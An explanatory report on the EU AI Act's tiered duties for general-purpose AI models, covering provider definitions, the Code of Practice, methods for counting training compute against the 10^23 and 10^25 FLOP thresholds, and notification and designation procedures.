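# Tiered legal duties for general-purpose AI models: evaluation, documentation and incident reporting in practice

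## Which laws set tiers for AI models and what each tier requires

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of work, including writing, answering questions and producing computer code, and other companies can build it into their own products. Since 2024, several legislatures have passed laws that place duties on the developers of these models. The laws sort models or developers into legal tiers, with heavier duties in the upper tiers. The most detailed is the European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024. In the United States, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 put safety duties on large developers of the most advanced models. South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes safety duties for systems trained with a very large amount of computation.

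The AI Act has two tiers for models. The lower tier covers every general-purpose AI model on the EU market and mainly requires disclosure. The upper tier covers the most capable models, termed "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in the Act. Their developers must also test them, reduce their dangers, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises both tiers through its AI Office.

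The Act also has a better-known scale of four risk levels, from minimal to unacceptable, which appears in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. That scale classifies AI systems, meaning finished applications, by what people use them for. Software that sorts job applicants' CVs is high-risk whatever model it uses. The model has its own tier, and a company that makes both the software and the model has both sets of duties.

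### Why the duties come in tiers, and why compute decides

Many products are built on a few models. A company that builds a medical chatbot on somebody else's model cannot meet its own legal duties without knowing what the model can and cannot do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this as the reason for the lower tier's documentation duties. The upper tier addresses the risk that a dangerous ability in one of the most advanced models can spread to everything that companies build on it. Finding such an ability takes expert testing, which is expensive and would turn up little in a weak model.

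To assign a model to a tier, a regulator needs some indication of how capable it is. The Commission judged it unfeasible to list the abilities that make a model general-purpose, so it chose training compute, the number of arithmetic steps used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal values) multiplied by the number of training examples, so a single threshold can replace separate ones for each. Developers can estimate compute fairly easily. Because they reserve computing capacity before a large training run starts, they can also tell in advance whether a model will exceed the threshold, whereas they can't test its capabilities until there is a model to test.

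The Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy. A model that only transcribes speech is a narrow tool even if training it took 10^24 FLOP, ten times the Commission's cutoff for general-purpose models. Better training methods also achieve the same ability with less compute, so a capable model can fall below a cutoff. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, note that such advances put the threshold in doubt before the EU had properly applied it.

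The developer also supplies the compute figure. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urged the EU to build the capacity to verify such declarations. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* says that the Commission may add benchmarks later and that the upper threshold is under review. For now, compute works tolerably as a first filter because the Act lets providers and the Commission argue about individual models afterwards.

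### Who counts as a provider

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It excludes models in research, development or prototyping that have not yet reached the market. The definition contains no numerical threshold, so the European Commission supplied one. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (text, code or speech), or images or video from text. The compute threshold is about what it takes to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset.

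The compute test is only indicative. A program that just plays chess is not a general-purpose model, however much compute it took to train, and a smaller model would be one if it turned out to have broad abilities.

The **provider** is the person or organisation that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges money. If company A pays company B to build a model and then releases it, A is the provider. If A uploads its model to a public repository run by company C, A is still the provider. When a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually the coordinator. A company that further trains another provider's model (a downstream modifier) can also become a provider if the change is large enough.

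**Placing on the market** means making the model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. This includes offering it as a download, through a website chatbot or mobile app, or through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model). Internal use can also count if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

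A company outside the EU has the same duties as one inside it once it releases a model there, and in most cases it must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before the release. To avoid these duties, it must clearly and unequivocally exclude the EU market. If another firm then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU anyway, the Commission would treat that firm as the model's provider.

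### What puts a model in the upper tier

A **systemic risk**, in the Act's sense, is one that arises specifically because a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities". The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of products that depend on the model.

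**High-impact capabilities** are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission expects this level to change as models improve.

A model can enter the upper tier in two ways under Article 51, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces as amended in July 2026. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure for the lower tier, has high-impact capabilities, though its provider may contest this. The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Its *General FAQ* presents designation as a way to reach risky models below the compute threshold.

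Hacker and colleagues object that the definition ties systemic risk to frontier models. Mid-range models can also cause large-scale manipulation, discrimination or false output if enough institutions depend on them. Financial regulators, who have worked with the idea of systemic risk for decades, focus on how failures spread, as when the collapse of local banks in the 1930s spread through the whole system. By the same logic, a small model deep inside critical infrastructure may be more dangerous than a huge one that few people use, but the compute threshold would cover only the huge one.

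Designation partly addresses this, because it would cover a small model that performs like a large one. It probably could not cover a widely used model with ordinary capabilities. Article 51 mentions "impact", but the definition of systemic risk requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and Hacker and colleagues find the same limit in the Act's designation criteria.

### The duties in each tier

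Article 53 sets four duties for the lower tier, and the European Commission's *Article 53* gives its current text. Article 55 adds four more for models with systemic risk, so a provider in the upper tier has all eight.

| Legal tier | Duty | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| All general-purpose AI models (Article 53) | Technical documentation | Keep a current record of the model, its training, its testing and its evaluation results, and supply it to the authorities on request |
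| All general-purpose AI models (Article 53) | Information for downstream firms | Tell companies that build the model into their systems enough to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties |
| All general-purpose AI models (Article 53) | Copyright policy | Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining |
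| All general-purpose AI models (Article 53) | Training-data summary | Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template |
| Models with systemic risk (Article 55) | Evaluation | Test the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave |
| Models with systemic risk (Article 55) | Risk mitigation | Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, release or use |
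| Models with systemic risk (Article 55) | Incident reporting | Track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, with possible corrective measures |
| Models with systemic risk (Article 55) | Cybersecurity | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately |

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties in the table, unless the model has systemic risk. Providers in the upper tier must also notify the Commission that they have such a model.

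### From the statute to daily practice

The articles are too short for a company to run a compliance programme from them alone. The Commission's guidelines, the Code of Practice and a set of templates add the detail, but they differ in legal force.

The Act binds every provider, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret it authoritatively. The guidelines, which are not binding, set out how the European Commission interprets the Act, mainly who has which duties. A company may disagree with that interpretation, but the Commission will base its enforcement on it and can fine the company.

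The Code of Practice describes what providers can do to meet their obligations. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and its Safety and Security chapter to Article 55. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

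The Code's Model Documentation Form is voluntary, like the rest of the Code, but providers must use the template for the training-data summary because Article 53 requires it.

The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". In its guidelines, the AI Office counts serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's parameters, as serious incidents. The Code sets specific deadlines, such as two days for an incident that affects critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company that has not signed the Code must still report without undue delay, but not within a fixed number of days.

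The Code is a stopgap until there are harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written for the Act. Following a harmonised standard will give a provider a legal presumption of conformity with the duties the standard covers, but following the Code does not.

### What signing the Code changes

A signatory can demonstrate compliance by following the Code. The European Commission then focuses its enforcement on whether the company is doing so, and may count the commitments in the company's favour when it sets a fine. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these advantages for the duties in that chapter.

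A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does, and must show "alternative adequate means" of meeting them. It must report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are enough. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* requires such documents to be submitted through EU SEND, a secure platform. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with the Code's, so the Code is likely to remain the point of comparison even for a company that refuses it. The company may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, since the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

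Companies that sign can still face questions from the regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and in November 2026 Uuk relayed a report that the Commission had asked them for more details about recent safety incidents.

The European Commission now lists 21 full signatories. The large American ones are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the best-known European ones are Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Mistral AI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. An earlier version of the list had 28 names. Eight of them, none a major model developer, are no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta has joined.

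xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. It accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", as TechInformed reported.

Meta refused the whole Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. Kaplan is partly right, because the Code contains procedures and deadlines that the Act does not spell out. But the Code is meant to supply that detail, and a company that dislikes the detail may propose its own. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

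### When the duties apply

The duties for both tiers have applied since 2 August 2025, and providers had to meet them at once for any model they placed on the market after that date. The Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It also promised to treat signatories that had not fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith, provided they worked with the AI Office towards full compliance.

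Enforcement, including fines, began on 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the EU had amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and, for systems inside regulated products, to August 2028. Enforcement against model providers went ahead on schedule, as the Commission confirmed in a statement covered by Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Xinhua also reports more than 180 signatories to a separate voluntary code on the Act's transparency rules for AI systems.

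Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run, the main stage in which a model acquires its general abilities, as a single model. Updates to an older model therefore keep the 2027 deadline, while a new pre-training run produces a new model with no grace period. Providers of older models need not retrain them where that is impossible, or reconstruct information about training data where that would be disproportionately burdensome. They must disclose and justify any such gap in the copyright policy and the training-data summary.

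## Counting training compute to find a model's tier

A provider finds its model's tier by estimating the training compute and comparing it with the thresholds of 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. The annex to the Commission's guidelines explains what to count and gives two methods for estimating the total. The arithmetic is simple, but deciding what to include is harder, because a model usually goes through several stages of training and other models may have generated part of its training data.

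The guidelines of 18 July 2025 are still current. The official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists no later version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to April and July 2026, apparently by mistake, but describes the same 10^23 test. The upper threshold hasn't changed either, although Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update it.

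### What to include in the total

For the 10^25 threshold, the Act looks at cumulative compute. Its preamble mentions pre-training, synthetic data generation (having a model write training material) and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). The European Commission considers a complete list impossible because methods change too quickly. Its general rule is to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, and in any case everything that directly updates the model's parameters. The guidelines then settle a number of cases:

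| Computation | Does it count towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and other later training | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that the public cannot access | Yes, including output that the provider discards |
| Training other models whose weights the provider merges, averages or uses as a starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the public can access | No |
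| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation, where a model learns from another model's output | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during training | No |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |

Excluding testing is easy to justify, since testing does not make a model more capable. Excluding public synthetic data is a practical concession, because a provider may be unable to tell it from the rest of the data it collects online. The guidelines give no reason for excluding parent models and reward models, even though these make the new model better.

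*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, also recommends counting compute by default and listing specific exclusions. It warns that any definition gives developers an incentive to choose methods that keep the official count low.

The count is narrower for the lower tier, where training compute means only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. A provider checking its model against the 10^23 threshold can therefore leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, but it must include that compute when checking against the 10^25 threshold.

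### Calculating from the model's architecture

A language model learns by processing text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer runs a forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. Total compute is the number of tokens processed multiplied by the number of operations both passes use per token.

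For large language models of the ordinary "dense" kind, which use all their parameters on every token, this comes to approximately

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters (the guidelines use the letter P) and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the two passes. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many, so it adds 4.

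Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is below 10^25, so the Act does not presume that the model has systemic risk. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens is well above the threshold:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

D counts a token every time the model trains on it. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion. A provider that entered 61 billion would understate the compute by a factor of 164.

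Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, for which N needs more care. Part of such a model consists of parallel blocks, the "experts", and a routing component sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters that work on a given token are the active parameters. The others perform no arithmetic for that token, so they add nothing to the compute. With 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, the result is

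6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

If this model has a trillion parameters in total, putting that number into the formula would give 9.3 × 10^25 operations, about thirty times too many, and would wrongly move the model into the upper tier. The guidelines do not mention mixture-of-experts models. They offer the formula only for "some dense" language models, for which it is correct to define N as the total number of parameters, as they do. Counting only active parameters follows from their more general rule, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations per pass.

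The formula also omits attention, the part of the computation that relates each token to the other tokens in the same passage. Attention takes more compute per token as the passage gets longer. The guidelines allow providers to neglect it if the model has well over one twelfth as many parameters as its input context has tokens. That condition is too lenient to be useful. For a context of a million tokens, one twelfth is about 83,000. Every language model on the market has far more parameters than that, yet attention over million-token passages can take more compute than everything counted in 6ND. A provider that trains extensively on very long documents should calculate attention separately.

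### Checking the result against the hardware

The other method ignores the model's design and starts from the machines:

C = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Peak FLOP per second is the most arithmetic a chip can do in theory. Utilisation is the share of that peak it reached on average during training. Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model trained on 16,000 chips for 54 days, or about 4.67 million seconds. Each chip has a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the guidelines' figure for Nvidia's H100, and ran at 40% utilisation:

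16,000 × (4.67 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

The architecture method gave 3.8 × 10^25, so the hardware figure is about 22% lower. Both are far enough above 10^25 to leave no doubt about the tier. The gap would disappear if the chips had run at 51% utilisation, or if the run had lasted 69 days. Utilisation is the input most prone to error. Some monitoring tools report the share of time a chip was busy, which can be close to 100% even when the chip does less than half of its peak arithmetic. Entering 100% as the utilisation here would give 7.4 × 10^25.

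Utilisation figures can also include the recomputation that the guidelines exclude, which the provider would then have to subtract. If the number of chips changed during training, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results. All operations count equally whatever their numerical precision, even though less precise ones take less time and energy.

The European Commission lets providers choose the method. Erben and colleagues would require both 6ND and the hardware method, because a large difference between the two results can point to a mistake or a false declaration. They also note that no standard method exists for measuring compute across different architectures and kinds of training. 6ND is usually simpler for pre-training a dense language model. The hardware method works for almost any model and is more convenient when training has many irregular stages.

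### How much error the Commission accepts

An estimate must be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. The provider must also document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. The margin exists partly because providers must make a first estimate before the large pre-training run starts, when they know only the planned number of chips and tokens.

Near the 10^25 threshold, a 30% margin of error can hide a change of tier. If a provider reports 8 × 10^24, the true figure may be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. Under the guidelines, the provider does not have to add 30% for safety, but it should closely monitor its actual and expected compute during training and throughout the model's life, so that it knows if the total will reach the threshold and can notify the Commission in time.

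The guidelines compare a provider's best estimate with 10^25, so a provider with an estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 cannot subtract the 30% margin and declare its model below the threshold.

### The 10^23 test for a general-purpose model

Under the test, a model is general-purpose if its training compute exceeds the 10^23 threshold and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The European Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities. Image and video generators usually do fewer things, but the Commission included them because they can produce a great variety of pictures.

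The result is only indicative. A music generator that sings lyrics meets the criteria because singing counts as speech, but the Commission does not consider it a general-purpose model if it can only make music.

By the 6ND formula, a model with one billion parameters reaches the threshold of 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion training tokens. To set the threshold, the Commission estimated the compute of eight widely used models of roughly that size, without naming them. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, fell below the threshold at an estimated 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another with only 600 million parameters exceeded it, at an estimated 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Developers therefore can't rely on a small parameter count to keep a model out of scope.

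The Commission's consultation draft proposed a lower figure of 10^22 (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). The Commission raised it tenfold after deciding that several of the models it had based that figure on were unrepresentative. Universities and non-profits had trained them purely for research, and the Commission did not think the Act should cover such models.

### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

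A downstream modifier takes on a provider's duties only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat a modification that uses more than one third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such an effect.

Suppose a company takes the 70-billion-parameter model from the first example. One third of 6.3 × 10^24 is 2.1 × 10^24. If the company fine-tunes all the parameters on 100 billion tokens of legal documents, it uses

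6 × (70 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^9) = 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP

That is less than 1% of the original compute, so the company does not become a provider. It would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original 15 trillion, to reach the limit. The number of parameters cancels out of the comparison, which is why the Commission preferred a relative limit to a fixed one. With a fixed limit, fine-tuning on the same data could make someone a provider if the model was large but not if it was small.

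The modifier may not know the original model's training compute, because many developers do not publish it. If it cannot estimate the figure either, it uses a third of the tier's threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (a third of 10^25) for an original model with systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP (a third of 10^23) for any other general-purpose model.

Suppose the legal-documents company knew nothing about how its 70-billion-parameter model was trained, except that it was in the lower tier. The same fine-tuning, at 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, would exceed the fallback limit, which is more than sixty times lower than the limit used before, and the company would become a provider. Since most models have used more compute than the minimum for their tier, the fallback will usually be stricter than the real one-third limit. Modifiers therefore have good reason to look for the original token count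 before using the fallback.

A company that becomes a provider in this way only has to document the changes it made and the new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the company takes on the duties of the upper tier.

A developer that modifies a lower-tier model may also move it into the upper tier. Suppose the developer adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP to the model that began with 6.3 × 10^24. The added compute equals 63% of the original, so the developer is a provider. The cumulative count includes the training behind any weights that a developer starts from, so the new model's total is 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts it in the upper tier. The guidelines do not include an example like this, but the result follows from their rules.

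The one-third rule applies only to a company that is independent of the original provider and does not act on its behalf. It can be unclear who is modifying the model when a customer fine-tunes it through the provider's API without holding the weights. The European Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor. An AI Office FAQ also treats operational control as relevant, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

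The Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach the one-third threshold today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. Its weakness is that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can substantially improve specific abilities with modest compute, as Erben and colleagues point out. The guidelines leave some room for this, since the threshold is only indicative and the underlying question is whether the model changed significantly. But they give no example of a modifier becoming a provider below the threshold.

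### Where the count goes wrong

Many errors come from applying 6ND only to the pre-training data. This leaves out **reinforcement learning**, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. The guidelines do not name reinforcement learning, but it counts because it updates parameters.

Training after pre-training can account for a large part of a model's total compute. According to an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite, the Chinese developer DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on this later training. If another provider spent 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and the same share on later stages, its total would be 1.06 × 10^25, and counting only pre-training would put the model in the wrong tier. Other developers of reasoning models have published little about how they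 divide their compute, so outsiders can rarely check how much they spend on later stages.

Generating the attempts also takes compute. The model produces them for its own training, so the rule on synthetic data should apply to them, including those the provider throws away. Generating a token needs only a forward pass, which takes about 2N operations instead of 6N. The hardware method may be easier to use for this stage, with a separate utilisation figure because chips often run at a different rate when they generate text.

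**Synthetic data** can change a model's tier in the same way. Suppose some of the 15 trillion tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model came from the 405-billion-parameter model, which wrote 5 trillion tokens, and the developer kept the best tenth. Generating all 5 trillion took

2 × (405 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) ≈ 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP

Adding this to the 6.3 × 10^24 for training gives about 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If the developer counted only the tenth that it kept, it would report 6.7 × 10^24. If it published the synthetic data, the compute used to generate that data would no longer count, and the total would fall to 6.3 × 10^24 even though the model would be the same. Erben and colleagues warn about this kind of incentive.

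In **distillation**, a provider can count too much compute or too little. Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters is trained on 15 trillion tokens written by the 405-billion-parameter model. Training the small model takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the parent does not count, and including it would wrongly push the small model over the 10^25 threshold. But the compute the parent used to write the tokens does count, unless the data is public. At 2 operations per parameter per token, that is at least 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold by itself. A provider that left out this compute too would report a total about eighteen times too low.

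This result follows from the wording of the annex, but it is odd. Generating the text with the parent model takes far more compute than training the small model, and a developer could avoid most of the generation compute by using a smaller parent.

Merged models cause trouble because merging can take a model over the threshold with almost no additional computation. A developer can average the weights of two models of the same design in minutes on a few machines. If each took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train independently, the merged model has a cumulative total of 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold even though both original models were in the lower tier. The guidelines do not cover how to count compute when both models descend from the same pre-training run. Counting the shared run once seems right, since the computation happened only once.

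Finally, a provider might count one model family as several models. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP on a pre-training run, then develops the result into a chatbot with another 1.2 × 10^24 and a programming assistant with another 1.1 × 10^24. Counted separately, the two come to 9.2 × 10^24 and 9.1 × 10^24, both below the 10^25 threshold. But the European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. Counted that way, the total is 1.03 × 10^25, and the Act presumes systemic risk. The guidelines contain no example with parallel versions like these, but adding them together is the most natural way to apply the rule.

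*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) concludes that, under the same rule, smaller versions of a large model remain general-purpose models if the large model met the test, even when they would not meet it alone. The guidelines do not settle whether a distilled model counts as a new model. They list distillation among the techniques a provider uses to develop a single model, but a distilled model can have a large pre-training run of its own, which would normally mark the start of a new model. A provider that distils its own upper-tier model could therefore argue for either reading.

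## Notifying the regulator and contesting the classification

A provider that expects its model to exceed 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission. *Article 52*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires notice "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will.

### When the two weeks start

For most large models, the notification deadline comes long before training ends, because the European Commission expects providers to estimate cumulative compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider has two weeks from then to notify the Commission. Suppose a company estimates on 1 March that a run starting in May will use 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. It must notify the Commission by 15 March.

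A company that estimates its training compute to be below the threshold does not have to notify the regulator at first. If it later plans a round of reinforcement learning that would take the total over 10^25 floating-point operations, the two-week notification period starts once it can reasonably foresee crossing the threshold.

Under the Commission's interpretation, the Act's exclusion of models still in development is unlikely to excuse a company from notifying before release. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, and Article 52 expressly covers a threshold that the model has yet to meet.

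Downstream modifiers must also notify the regulator if they start from a model with high-impact capabilities and use more than a third as much compute to modify it as was originally used to train it.

### What to file

The notification is short. It gives the estimated compute in FLOP to two significant figures and explains how the provider arrived at that figure, including any approximations made for lack of precise information. The provider needs to add evidence about the model's abilities only if it wants to contest the classification.

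The provider or its authorised representative files the notification through EU SEND, the platform that the European Commission also requires for reassessment requests and incident reports. The Commission lists a dedicated email address for providers that need to notify, and the AI Office has practical guidance for them.

If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can itself designate the model and fine the provider. The upper-tier duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, so the provider may already have been breaching them for months.

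### Rebutting the presumption

A provider can submit arguments with its notification that its model does not belong in the upper tier despite its compute. Article 52 allows for such cases only "exceptionally", and the provider must produce the evidence. The European Commission will ask whether the arguments "manifestly" call into question the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities.

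To succeed on this ground, the provider has to show that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The guidelines ask for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished. One way to make a forecast is a scaling analysis, in which the developer trains several small models, measures how their scores improve with compute and extends the curve to the planned size. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capability:

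- the model's architecture, number of parameters and expected context length;
- the number of training examples, and how the provider selected and processed the data;
- the training techniques;
- the types of input and output, and the tools the model is expected to use.

The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. In 2023, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have had a little over half the compute of GPT-4, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, puts at 2.1 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, is 4.6 × 10^26, nearly forty times the hypothetical model's compute. If the model's benchmark scores are also far behind, its provider now has a serious argument against the classification, which it would not have had in 2023.

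A provider may instead accept that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission does not accept the provider's safeguards as a reason, because it considers that the model still poses the risks and that the safeguards are part of how the provider must manage them. The Commission's guidelines give no example of an argument that would succeed.

Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision and lets it respond and see the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, but the upper-tier duties apply while the provider contests the classification.

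If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider of its decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that the information it gave was substantially incomplete or wrong. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

### Designation by the Commission

To designate a model below the compute threshold, the Commission must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

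- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute;
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is and which tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it;
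- the number of registered end users.

The Annex gives no method for weighing these criteria, and the only figure it sets is for the number of business users.

The scientific panel can alert the Commission to such a model. It has up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI providers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel's members to vote for an alert, which means 31 votes if the panel is full. Once the AI Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide what to do.

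Under the regulation, the AI Office must respond to an alert by either closing it or starting measures under Articles 91 to 93, which cover requests for information, evaluations and corrective action. Oddly, these options do not include designation, although Article 52 allows the Commission to designate a model after an alert. The omission probably matters little, since the Commission can designate a model without an alert.

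Six months after a designation, a provider can ask the Commission to reassess it. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

| How the model enters the upper tier | When the duties start | What the provider can do under Article 52 |
|---|---|---|
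| The provider notifies the Commission that the model meets the compute threshold | When the model meets the condition | Submit arguments with the notification |
| The Commission designates a model that the provider failed to notify | When the model met the condition, even if that was before the designation | No specific procedure |
| The Commission designates a model under Annex XIII | When the Commission informs the provider | Request reassessment after six months, for new reasons |

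Article 52 grants reassessment only to providers of models designated under Annex XIII. A model that entered the upper tier because of its compute may fall far behind the leading models within two years, but its provider has no express right to have the classification reviewed.

The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It does not appear to have announced any designation so far.

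### The case for a compute threshold

Compute is known before training and is easy to check. Both sides in a dispute can recalculate it from chip records and token counts. Disputes about capability are harder to settle, because the result depends on which tests the evaluators choose and how much effort they put into them.

This advantage depends on the developer keeping honest records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds the same weakness in compute rules outside the EU.

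Compute is also a fairly good indicator of ability. Epoch AI tested this by estimating language models' training compute from their benchmark scores. For models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error is small when models differ in compute by a factor of a thousand or more, but large close to a threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, but Epoch AI's estimate was 1.5 × 10^25. For a version of Meta's Llama 3 trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the estimate was even further off, at 2.0 × 10^25.

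### The case against it

CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warns that compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk because better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. It also objects that a compute threshold departs from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on a particular technique.

Developers can also keep a capable model below the threshold on purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model answers questions. The EU's counting rules limit the first three, because a developer must include the compute behind any weights it starts from, but they don't limit the fourth. A model that "thinks" for longer before it answers can solve harder problems with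 no further training, and the thresholds that *Beyond Training* reviews place no duties on compute used this way.

The number of models above 10^25 FLOP is growing. Epoch AI has identified 33 and cannot rule out another 22, though those are probably below the threshold. Its list does not count fine-tuned versions separately and stops around mid-2025, so the true number is now higher. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

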